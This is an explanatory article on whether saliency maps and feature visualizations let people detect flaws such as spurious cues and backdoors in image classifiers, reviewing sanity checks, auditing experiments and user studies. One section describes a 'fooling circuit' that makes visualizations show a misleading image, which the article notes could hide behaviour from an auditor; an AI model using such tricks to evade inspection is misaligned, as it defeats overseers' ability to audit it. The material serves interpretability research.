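# Can people reliably detect model flaws from visual explanations, and how should this be tested?

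## Visual explanations, model flaws and what reliable detection means

A visual explanation is a picture computed from an image model to show what the model relies on. Developers and auditors use such pictures when they worry that a model that scores well on accuracy gets its answers for the wrong reasons. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical case. An engineer receives a model trained to detect arthritis in knee X-rays, which will soon be used in a hospital. She doesn't know that the model relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays instead of the bone. She gets heatmaps laid over some of the X-rays, with bright areas marking the regions that strongly influenced the model's output, and must decide whether the model is fit to use.

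The engineer is invented, but real models have this problem. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered chest X-rays from three hospital systems and found that a network could identify which system an image came from almost without error. It had learned to detect, among other things, a metal token that technicians place on the patient and that appears in the corner of the image. Pneumonia was far more common in one system's images than in another's (34.2% against 1.2%), so a model that identifies the hospital system can score well on pneumonia detection without using the lungs. Newer models have the same weakness. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports a model that used pacemaker wires and EKG leads to separate abnormal chest X-rays from normal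 ones. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found signs of reliance on chest drains in a medical model trained on images and text.

### From network to picture

An image classifier takes in an image as a grid of numbers and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. It computes these scores through layers of simple units joined by adjustable weights, of which the network that Zech and colleagues used has about seven million. A last step turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit a large set of labelled images. This procedure does not favour the bone over the tag, so the classifier can use anything that separates the labels in the training images.

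A saliency map is a picture laid over one input image that marks how much each region counted towards the model's output. The simplest version comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. It measures how strongly the score for a label would react to a tiny change in each pixel:

$$M_{ij} = \max_{k} \left| \frac{\partial S_c(I)}{\partial I_{ijk}} \right|_{I = I_0}$$

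Here $M_{ij}$ is the brightness of the map at row $i$ and column $j$, and $I_0$ is the image being examined. $S_c(I)$ is the score that the network gives to label $c$ for an image $I$, before conversion to a probability. $I_{ijk}$ is the value of colour channel $k$ (red, green or blue) at that pixel. The fraction is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with that value. The vertical bars drop the sign, and the maximum keeps the channel with the largest effect. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all pixels and channels.

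If the score were a weighted sum of pixel values, the map would show the size of the weights. A deep network is not a weighted sum, so the gradient describes it only very close to $I_0$. A bright tag therefore means that small changes to the tag would change the score, but it does not directly show what would happen if the tag were removed.

Several variants of the gradient method are meant to produce a cleaner picture. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds them up along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network.

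*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works with a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. That layer holds small grids, called feature maps, each of which records where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the label's score with respect to every cell of a feature map and averages these gradients into one weight for the map. It then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the maps together, and sets negative totals to zero. The resulting map is coarse. In the older networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, it has 14 by 14 cells, so on an image 224 pixels wide each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, and a small tag can blur into the tissue beside it. Because negative totals are set to zero, the map shows only evidence for the chosen label, so a tag that pushes the model away from "arthritis" will not light up on the map for "arthritis".

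LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs no access to the inside of the model. It cuts the image into patches of similar pixels, called super-pixels, and makes many copies with a random selection of patches greyed out. It runs the model on every copy, then fits a simple weighted sum that predicts the model's output from which patches were visible, giving more influence to copies close to the original. The explanation shows the patches with the largest positive weights. If the tag has a patch to itself, copies that show the tag will score high for arthritis and copies that hide it will score low, so its weight will be large. If the tag shares a patch with a piece of bone, LIME cannot separate the two. The explanation therefore depends heavily on how the image is cut, and *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) points out that the number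 of patches depends on both the image and the segmentation algorithm. Some cues are not located in any particular patch. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no selection of patches can explain.

A feature visualization involves no particular input. It is an image synthesised to activate a chosen unit or output of the network strongly. For an output label, Simonyan and colleagues look for

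$$I^{*} = \arg\max_{I} \; \left( S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2 \right)$$

where $I$ runs over all possible images and $I^{*}$ is the one that makes the expression in brackets largest. $S_c(I)$ is again the score for label $c$, $\lVert I \rVert_2^2$ is the sum of the squared pixel values, and $\lambda$ is a number that sets how heavily extreme pixel values count against an image. The software starts from a blank or random image, computes the gradient of the expression with respect to the pixels, shifts every pixel a little in the direction that raises it, and repeats. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. To visualise a unit inside the network, one puts that unit's activation in place of $S_c$. The search finds a good image, though not necessarily the best one.

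With such a weak penalty, the image is often full of fine-grained noise that activates the network but doesn't look like anything recognisable. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, reviews the remedies. One can penalise fine detail, shift and rotate the image slightly between steps so that only patterns that withstand these changes remain, or restrict the search to images that are realistic according to a second model. The last option gives the most lifelike pictures, but it may then be unclear which parts come from the network and which from the second model, which is a problem for someone looking for flaws in the network. One image may also show only one of several things a unit responds to. The article shows a unit that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies.

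In principle, a feature visualization could still help the engineer where saliency maps cannot, because the synthesised image for "arthritis" might show a tag even if she has no tagged X-ray.

### Kinds of flaw

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) sorts flaws by whether they arise in the training data, the model itself, or the input at the time of use.

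The hospital tag is a spurious cue, an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. Its presence in the data does not make the model flawed because, as *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) stresses, the model may not use it. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) test for use directly by adding the cue to images that the model had assigned to other labels and counting how often its answer switches to the label that goes with the cue. They classify a model as spurious if it switches more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switches less than 10% of the time for every cue.

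Mislabelled training data is a different defect. If a tenth of the dogs in the training set are labelled "bird", the model may use the right part of the picture and still have learned something wrong about it. Weights can also be damaged after training, for example when a bug resets part of the network to random values. Unfamiliar inputs are images unlike anything in the training set, such as a dog whose breed is not among the model's labels. The model must still assign one of those labels.

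Hidden triggers, or backdoors, fall outside this scheme because Adebayo and colleagues consider only unintended flaws. To create a backdoor, someone deliberately trains the model to give a chosen answer whenever a small pattern appears in the image. The model can behave normally on every image without the pattern, and a saliency map for such an image need not show anything odd.

Some of these flaws are easier to notice than others without an explanation. A model with damaged weights, or one facing unfamiliar inputs, often produces visibly wrong labels. But a model with a spurious cue or a trigger can be right on nearly every image from the hospital that supplied its training data. Visual explanations would be most useful for detecting these last two flaws, if people could read them.

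### Hit rates, false alarms and base rates

Impressions are a poor guide to whether they can. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that a striking graphic can produce a strong feeling of comprehension whether or not it is faithful to the model, and they ask for controlled experiments with people. Such experiments mostly use a planted flaw, a defect that the experimenters build into a model so that they know the right answer. (An early case is the husky and wolf classifier of Ribeiro and colleagues, which went by the snow in the background.)

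Two rates then measure how well viewers detect flaws. The hit rate is the share of flawed models they call flawed, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound models they call flawed. Both are needed because a viewer who calls every model flawed has a perfect hit rate.

The usefulness of a given hit rate and false alarm rate depends on how common flaws are. If 10 of 100 models are flawed, viewers with a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 30% would flag, on average, 7 flawed models and 27 sound ones.

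| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed models | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Sound models | 27 | 63 | 90 |
| Total | 34 | 66 | 100 |

Only 7 of the 34 flagged models are flawed, about one in five. The inspection is not worthless, since a flagged model is now twice as likely to be flawed as one drawn at random, and a passed model less than half as likely. But four out of five alarms send someone looking for a fault that is not there. In general, if $p$ is the share of models with a flaw, $h$ the hit rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, the share of flagged models that really are flawed is

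$$\frac{hp}{hp + f(1-p)}$$

The figure would be much higher in an experiment where half the models are flawed. With the same viewers, 70% of the flagged models would then be flawed. Fewer false alarms would also raise the figure substantially. With 10 flawed models in 100 again, but a false alarm rate of 5%, about 61% of the flags would be correct.

The rates also need to be compared with a no-explanation baseline, in which participants see only the inputs and the model's outputs. Suppose that viewers in this condition catch 60% of the flawed models and wrongly flag 20% of the sound ones. Adding the pictures has then raised both the hit rate and the false alarm rate by ten points. Viewers have become more suspicious, with no clear gain in telling good models from bad, and in the example above the share of flags that are correct would have fallen from 25% to 21%. Reliable detection therefore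 means a high hit rate and a low false alarm rate, with viewers distinguishing flawed from sound models better than they do without the pictures. The rates required depend on how much harm a miss or a false alarm would do.

What viewers know beforehand also matters. Experimenters would call the engineer in the opening case a blinded participant, because nobody has told her which flaw to look for. Someone who already suspects the tag has a much easier job, since they only need to check whether the explanation highlights it.

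### Four questions in one

Between a flawed model and a good decision lie several steps, and studies often measure one of them and draw conclusions about another.

Visual explanations may not reveal a flaw, because some cues have no specific location in the image and others are invisible to people. In the network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise hospitals, an average of 35.7 out of 49 image regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A plain heatmap of such a model is bright nearly everywhere, and the researchers had to subtract the average before the metal token stood out. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists sex, age and race among the attributes that can act as unintended predictors in medical images, and calls for methods that work even when people cannot see the signal.

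Whether viewers notice a visible flaw depends partly on which pictures they open. The engineer needs a map for a tagged X-ray, computed for the label that goes with the tag. Otherwise, she has to spot something wrong in maps of untagged images. Experts also overlook things. At one of the hospitals Zech and colleagues studied, emergency scans had inverted colours and distinctive text, and the researchers noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

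Knowing what a highlighted region means is harder still. A layperson may think a chest drain is a sensible basis for identifying a collapsed lung on an X-ray, while a radiologist will recognise it as the treatment and not the disease. A highlight also only suggests that the model's answer depends on the region. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that saliency maps highlighted the markers that show left and right. They then tested whether the model relied on these markers by swapping them between COVID-positive and COVID-negative X-rays. The predictions shifted with the markers, and by more than when the researchers swapped random patches of the same size.

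The same kind of check can also fail to confirm a suspected flaw. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, found a component that focused on corner text in 62% of 200 chest X-rays. Switching it off in a diagnostic model changed 5% of the predictions, and changed them no more often for the X-rays where the component had focused on the text. They conclude that other components carry the same information. That may be right, but the diagnosis may instead hardly depend on the text. Their results can't rule this out, because when they erased the text, they measured the component's attention but not the diagnosis.

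In a 2020 experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, the visual explanations highlighted a planted background, and most participants said that the explanations had not highlighted what they expected. Some of them still recommended the model for sale. A study that records only the final verdict cannot show whether such a failure happened because the explanation didn't reveal the flaw, or because the viewer didn't notice it, didn't recognize it as a flaw, or didn't act on it. If each of these four steps succeeded 80% of the time, given success in the steps before it, an engineer would stop the flawed model in about 41% of cases.

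## Tests without people: whether the picture shows the flaw

If a flawed model and a sound one produce the same picture for every image, viewers will flag both equally often, however expert they are, so their hit rate will equal their false alarm rate. If the pictures differ, the limit depends on how well they can be told apart. Suppose half the pictures come from flawed models and half from sound ones, and the best possible classifier, given one picture at a time, sorts a share $a$ of them correctly. The hit rate of viewers who also see one picture at a time can then exceed their false alarm rate by at most $2a - 1$, which is 20 percentage points if $a$ is 0.6.

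Researchers can learn a lot without recruiting participants by taking models that differ in a known way and measuring whether their visual explanations differ too.

### Randomising the model

The largest difference a test can create is between a trained network and one with random weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) started with a trained network and replaced its weights with random numbers one layer at a time, from the output back to the input, until every layer was random. At each step, it recomputed the saliency map for the same image. If the map hardly changes, it cannot help anyone debug the model, because it does not depend on what the model learned.

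They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. A map that looks the same for this network as for one trained on the true labels cannot explain how the images relate to the labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Both methods produced almost the same maps even when every weight was random. The result for Integrated Gradients depended on whether the researchers kept the signs of the values. With the signs, the rank correlation between old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Without them, the maps remained similar, and the bird in the test photograph was still visible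 after they had randomised several blocks of the network.

This is partly because Integrated Gradients multiplies a sum of gradients by the difference between each pixel and a black baseline image, so the map is zero wherever the input is black. The map for a white digit on a black background will therefore look like the digit even if the gradients are pure noise.

The structure of the network contributes too. Adebayo and colleagues worked this out for a tiny network that slides one filter of three by three weights over a grey image, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient of its output $s$ with respect to the pixel at position $p$ is

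$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_p} = \sum_{q \in N(p)} a_q\, w_{q-p}$$

where $N(p)$ is the block of nine positions centred on $p$, $w_{q-p}$ is the filter's weight for the step from $p$ to $q$, and $a_q$ is 1 if the filter's response at $q$ is positive and 0 otherwise. In a uniform part of the image, all nine values of $a$ are the same, so neighbouring pixels get the same gradient. At an edge the pattern of ones and zeros changes, and so does the gradient. The map therefore traces edges even if the weights are random.

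An edge detector marks sharp transitions in an image without using a model, yet its output looks very similar to some saliency maps. The edges also often fall on the object named in the label. An engineer who sees the outline of the knee joint highlighted may take this as evidence that the model uses the bone, even though the outline would be highlighted for any model.

Researchers still use these tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both to models that locate objects in a scene. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight test to a new image classifier and takes the low correlation as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The test can't support that conclusion, because passing it only rules out a map that ignores the weights.

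The difference between passing and failing is also not always clear. On one of the 2018 similarity measures, which compares the local structure of two images, Grad-CAM maps from the large photo classifier scored about as high after randomisation as maps from the two methods that failed.

An inaccurate picture can also produce false alarms. ProtoTree is a classifier that explains its answers by matching parts of a new image to patches of training images. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, found that 35.4% of the learned patches seemed to show background instead of the bird when drawn with ProtoTree's standard method, compared with 0.5% when drawn with a more faithful one. A viewer of the standard pictures would have reported a background bias that the model mostly did not have. Blacking out the pixels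 that the standard method marked as most important affected the match barely more than blacking out random pixels.

### Comparing flawed models with sound ones

A hospital tag changes a model far less than randomising its weights does. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, looked for smaller differences of this kind. They used 12 normal networks, trained on the photo collection ImageNet with different random starting points, and 24 abnormal ones with the same architecture. For a given photo, let $z$ be the picture from the network under test and $z_1, \dots, z_{12}$ the pictures from the normal networks. The anomaly score is

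$$A = \frac{\text{average distance from } z \text{ to } z_1, \dots, z_{12}}{\text{average distance among } z_1, \dots, z_{12}}$$

The distance comes from a separate trained network and roughly follows human judgements of how similar two images are. Denain and Steinhardt averaged the score over 50 photos and counted a network as detected if its average was higher than each of the 12 normal networks' averages. A thirteenth normal network would have the highest average by chance about once in 13 tries.

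Besides saliency maps they tested caricatures, a kind of feature visualization in which the software synthesises an image that excites a layer in the same way as a given photo does. The table gives the number of networks that each method detected. (Guided Grad-CAM did exactly as well as Grad-CAM.)

| Abnormality | Networks | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
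|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stark, mostly with lower accuracy | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Backdoor | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Spurious cue | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Trained on blurred faces | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One class missing from training | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The methods did well on the networks that an ordinary accuracy test would mostly have caught, but the best method detected half of the 14 subtler cases. Four networks were trained with a spurious cue, the number of the correct class printed in the bottom right corner of some or all training images. Grad-CAM detected only one of these four.

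The 50 photos contained no printed numbers and no backdoor triggers, so the test matched the situation of an engineer who has only untagged X-rays. Denain and Steinhardt then made the task easier by mixing 40 ordinary images with 40 on which the network behaves abnormally, such as photos with the number added. They computed the AUROC, which is the probability that a random abnormal image gets a higher anomaly score than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5. Saliency maps scored at least 0.94 on backdoors. On the printed number, Integrated Gradients scored 0.77 to 0.85 for three of the networks but only 0.42 for the one trained with the number on every image. Grad-CAM scored between 0.53 and 0.55.

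Guided Backpropagation perfectly separated triggered images from ordinary ones for all six backdoored networks, although it had failed the randomisation tests in 2018. A method can evidently be insensitive to randomised weights and still carry information about a particular flaw. It therefore seems wrong to discard a method for every purpose because it failed those tests.

Denain and Steinhardt designed their tests to be easy. Their normal networks differed only in their random starting points, whereas those in practice differ in other ways too, and half of the backdoors came from altering 30% to 50% of the training data. They therefore argue that a failure is strong evidence against a method, while a success proves little. This seems right for the overall pattern, but individual entries in the table are less reliable. When they replaced the network that measures distance, the number of backdoors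 that Guided Backpropagation detected changed from four to either one or five, depending on the replacement. Measuring distance over the whole picture may also miss a small mark in the corner that a person would notice.

### Training a classifier to read the pictures

A classifier trained on the explanations can detect differences that a general-purpose distance measure misses. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, trained 100 models that relied on a planted cue and 100 that did not, for each of three cues: a small square, a vertical stripe, and faint noise over the whole image. They computed explanations from 70 models of each kind and trained a classifier to predict which kind of model each explanation came from. The score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 models, where 50% is no better than chance.

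The idea comes from information theory. If the classifier were perfect for its task, its average error, measured in bits, would be

$$\ell = 1 - D_{JS}$$

where $D_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. It is 0 if the sets are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers fall short of this, so the researchers report plain accuracy, which one can compare across very different kinds of explanation. They object that the similarity measures which Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues used in 2022 do not allow this.

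These are the scores for Integrated Gradients maps on two collections of computer-generated shapes. "No cue" refers to the hardest images, which neither contain the cue nor belong to the class that goes with it.

| Cue | dSprites, all images | dSprites, no cue | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, no cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 80% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83% | 69% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
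| Noise | 72% | 61% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

The "no cue" columns cover the hardest images, yet on 3dshapes the classifier surprisingly identified flawed models from their real heatmaps almost every time. The researchers had constructed ideal heatmaps for comparison, which highlight the cue when a flawed model uses it and the shape otherwise. On these images, the ideal maps are the same for both kinds of model, so the classifier could only guess. With the real maps, it must have used some side effect of the flaw on the rest of the map, but Cardozo and colleagues could see no obvious signal in those maps that a person could use.

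They didn't test any viewers, so this last point is their own impression. The classifier also had a large advantage over the engineer, because it had learned from labelled explanations of 140 models, half of them with the cue in question, while she has one model and no labels. The result is good evidence that saliency maps contain traces of spurious cues, at least for simple shapes, but very weak evidence that she could find them.

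### Feature visualizations of something else

A feature visualization reveals little about how a unit responds to other inputs, because two functions can have the same maximum and differ everywhere else. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) call a visualization method unreliable if two units can have the same visualization but behave differently on relevant data, and they built such units.

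Their "fooling circuit" takes a unit $F$ that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to donuts. A small added classifier $E$ outputs 1 for natural photos and 0 for the synthetic images that occur during a visualization. One can write the wiring as

$$B = \max(0,\, D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\, F - k(1 - E)), \qquad A = B + C$$

with $k$ a very large number. For a photo, $E = 1$, so $B$ is zero and the new unit $A$ responds exactly as the feather unit does. The search for a visualization starts from noise, where $E = 0$. Now $C$ is zero and only the donut unit affects $A$, so the search climbs towards a donut and never leaves the region of synthetic images. The finished picture shows a donut, although the unit ignores donuts in photos.

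The classifier is easy to build because synthetic images look nothing like photos at any stage of the search, and it was right 99.49% of the time. The researchers put a copy of the circuit behind every output of an ImageNet network. This let them shuffle the visualizations among the labels or make one show the Mona Lisa, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

They also did this without a classifier. Visualizations usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photo does, so the researchers added a component that stays inactive until the unit's response exceeds the strongest seen on photos, and then takes over. This gave all 512 units in a layer of another network nearly the same visualization without changing the network's accuracy.

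A company might do this to hide something from an auditor, but Geirhos and colleagues consider that rarely plausible and offer the circuits mainly as a proof of concept. For ordinary debugging, it matters more whether unmanipulated networks have a similar problem. The team tested this by comparing, layer by layer, the units that respond to a visualization for "cat" with those that respond to real photos of cats, using the similarity among cat photos as the upper limit. They found that networks process visualizations largely along different paths from photos. They also proved that feature visualization can be guaranteed reliable only if one already knows a lot about the network, and never for a black box. They say the pictures can still be useful for forming guesses, but an engineer who sees no hospital tag in the visualization for "arthritis" can't conclude that the model ignores tags.

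### Errors at a new hospital

Most of these experiments used planted flaws and everyday photos or simple shapes. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, studied models' own mistakes instead, which is closer to the engineer's situation. They trained two classifiers, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then tested both on 25,554 X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi, which gave 303,768 decisions per model on up to 12 findings, such as fluid or a collapsed lung. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models flagged as present were wrong.

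The researchers reduced each saliency map to one number, the "anatomical enrichment":

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the highlighting that falls inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the chest region covers}}$$

$E$ is 1 for a map with its highlighting spread evenly and would be below 1 for a map concentrated on a metal token in the corner.

Before the analysis they fixed three hypotheses:

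- For the same finding, maps are less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital than at the NIH.
- Among flagged findings, wrong ones have less concentrated maps than correct ones.
- Adding enrichment to the model's own confidence makes it easier to detect errors at a new hospital.

Only the convolutional network's results matched the prediction about new hospitals. Its Grad-CAM maps were less concentrated for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and were not more concentrated for any finding at either site. The transformer's maps were more concentrated for some findings and less concentrated for others.

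The other two hypotheses matter more to someone looking for errors. The table shows how well enrichment separated correct flags from wrong ones, again as an AUROC where 0.5 is guessing, and how much it added to a detector based on confidence. That detector used how far the model's output was from its decision threshold and how closely the outputs for an X-ray and its mirror image agreed. The researchers fitted it on NIH patients, as anyone using it would have to do before moving the model to a new hospital.

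| Hospital | Model | Enrichment alone | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Convolutional | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| NIH | Transformer | 0.524 | +0.000 |
| Stanford | Convolutional | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Stanford | Transformer | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| Hanoi | Convolutional | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| Hanoi | Transformer | 0.522 | +0.002 |

Distance from the threshold alone scored between 0.61 and 0.69, which is modest but in every case better than enrichment. The confidence intervals exclude a gain of more than 0.011 from adding enrichment.

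Hanoi is the odd case. Enrichment was informative there for the convolutional network, yet it made the detector worse. At the NIH, more concentrated maps had been slightly more often wrong, so the fitted detector counted concentration against a flag. In Hanoi the relation ran the other way. Refitting the detector with local labels removed the harm but brought no clear gain for flagged findings. (It did help somewhat with findings that the models had missed, by 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four combinations of model and new hospital.)

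In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's flags were wrong. Keeping only the half in which the network was more confident lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps lowered it to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting flags by map concentration was slightly worse than keeping them all.

Grad-CAM passed the weight randomisation test on both models, so these maps did depend on what the models had learned. They still did not show which answers were wrong. For the convolutional network there is a simple connection between map and answer. Before one removes the negative values, the Grad-CAM map $M_c$ for finding $c$ satisfies, up to a constant factor,

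$$\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = HW\,(z_c - b_c)$$

where $H$ and $W$ are the map's height and width, $z_c$ is the score for the finding and $b_c$ is a constant. The map spreads the score out over the image and is no independent check on it. In principle the location of the evidence could still reveal errors. But a confident false alarm comes from strong evidence for the finding, and this evidence usually lies in the chest, just as it does for a correct answer.

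Enrichment is a coarse measure, which limits what we can conclude from it about spurious cues. A model that relied on chest drains could get an excellent score, because the drains lie inside the chest region. A radiologist looking at the same map might recognise the drain, but Chapagai and colleagues ran no study with readers. Their result is evidence against trusting an answer if the heatmap is on the lungs, which is probably how many people would use such a map.

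### Many maps at once

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, argue that ruling out a flaw by inspecting individual heatmaps requires going through a great many, because many images do not contain the cue. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) instead computes heatmaps for a whole dataset and groups similar ones. In an easy case with handwritten digits, where half of the zeros were red, the heatmaps for the zeros formed two clear clusters, one for classification by colour and one for classification by shape.

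Delzer and Bender mainly compare ways of correcting flawed models. Most of these methods require knowing which images contain the cue, so they used SpRAy to find those images automatically. They deliberately made the conditions hard by using only 800 training images in most datasets, as few as eight of which broke the link between cue and label. SpRAy worked poorly with such rare exceptions and with complex cues such as a person's gender. The correction method that worked most consistently does not require finding the images that contain the cue, because it uses counterfactual images, which show how an input must change for the model's answer to change.

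### Simulated viewers

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) replaced the study participant with a classifier. Their method, SimEvals, trains this "agent" to answer the same question a participant would, using the same material.

One of their simulations recreated part of the 2020 experiment by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, in which people judged dog-breed classifiers. The flaw was mislabelled training data. An agent that saw the images and the model's predictions detected it with more than 95% accuracy. An agent that saw the images and saliency maps reached 50% to 65%, where guessing gives 50%. This makes sense because a model trained on wrong labels gives visibly wrong answers, and the map adds no comparable clue. Since the agent with the maps did not see the predictions, the simulation shows that maps are a poor substitute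 for predictions, but not whether showing both would help. It also did not cover spurious cues, which the researchers could not recreate because the original code was unavailable.

With a different flaw, the order reversed. Chen and colleagues trained models to predict income from census data, but corrupted some of the training sets by replacing the ages of some high earners with the average age. Given the predictions for 1,000 people, the agent identified the corrupted models 67% of the time. Given scores from SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the input features, it was right 100% of the time. With the scores for a single person, its accuracy was 63%, so here too it needed explanations for many people to detect the flaw reliably.

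The researchers then gave the same task to paid online participants, 20 per condition. They drew the 1,000 explanations as scatter plots and gave participants 15 practice questions with feedback. Participants who saw SHAP plots answered 67% of the questions correctly, compared with 41% for those who saw only predictions. The plots helped, as the simulation had suggested, but people still got a third of the answers wrong even though the plots contained enough information for a perfect score.

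An agent's failure is not conclusive either because, as Chen and colleagues point out, people still learn some tasks better than a classifier does. People can also misread an explanation in ways that no agent reproduces. In another of their tasks, participants predicted whether making a piece of furniture longer would raise the price that a model gave it. With LIME scores, the agent reached 99.7% accuracy and people reached 69%. In a pilot version, many participants took a positive score for length to mean that a longer item would cost more, which is not what the score measures.

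## Deciding whether to release a model with a planted flaw

A direct way to test visual explanations is to show people those for a flawed model and ask whether they would trust the model and whether they would sell it. The engineer with the knee X-rays faces a similar decision.

### Huskies and wolves

Ribeiro and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind to test LIME. They trained a simple classifier on 20 photos, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

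The 27 participants were graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photos with the classifier's predictions. The classifier was right on eight and misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten photos with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

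| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The rise from 12 to 25 is too large to be chance, since at least 13 students started naming snow and at most two stopped. But other things besides the explanations changed between the two rounds. The students had spent more time with the photos, two of which almost gave the answer away, and a repeated question can seem like a hint that the first answer was incomplete. The experiment had no control group that saw the photos twice without explanations, which would have shown how much these things contributed. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a later experiment on husky and wolf photos that had separate groups with explanations, without them, and with uninformative saliency maps.

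The drop in trust is less certain because the totals do not show how many students changed their minds in each direction. If seven lost trust and nobody gained it, a result this lopsided would occur by chance about 1.6% of the time. If ten lost trust and three gained it, the figure is 9%.

The experiment also had no sound classifier for comparison, so we can't estimate the false alarm rate. Students who saw LIME's patches for a good classifier might have become more distrustful too. And 17 of the 27 already distrusted this classifier before they saw any explanation, perhaps because it got two photos in ten wrong. I think the result shows at most that people with some training can usually understand a highlighted patch of snow when the photos already suggest that the classifier relies on snow.

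### A dog-breed classifier for sale

The 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues included a model with no planted flaw and models with several kinds of flaw. Its 54 participants were recruited through a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported experience with machine learning. They played quality testers at a start-up that sells animal classifiers. For each model, they saw photos of dogs from four breeds at a time, with the predicted breed and a saliency map made with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. They rated whether the model was "ready to be sold to customers" on a scale from 1 ("Definitely Not") to 5 ("Definitely") and gave a reason.

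The study had five conditions. The first used a normal classifier. The second used a classifier with a randomised last layer, and the third used one trained on random labels. In the fourth, the normal classifier had to label breeds it had never seen. The fifth used a classifier that had learned a spurious cue, because the researchers had put each breed in front of its own background in all the training photos. For example, Chihuahuas appeared against a blue sky and pugs on a highway. The test photos had the same backgrounds, so this classifier could name the right breed without using the dog.

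| Saliency map | Normal model: median (mean) | Spurious model: median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 (3.88) | 2 (2.35) |
| SmoothGrad | 4 (3.77) | 2 (1.98) |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 (2.81) | 3 (3.05) |

Participants rejected the other flawed conditions more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1 for the model trained on random labels, for example. But they mostly cited the models' wrong predictions as their reason, not the maps. The maps might not have helped them much. In a separate test, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps for the same training image from a model trained on it with the right label and one trained on it with the wrong label. The maps looked much alike for every method. The researchers add that people may depend less on predictions in tasks where they have no expertise. Most people couldn't tell whether a prediction of knee arthritis was wrong, for example, though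 they can see that a pug is not a Saint Bernard.

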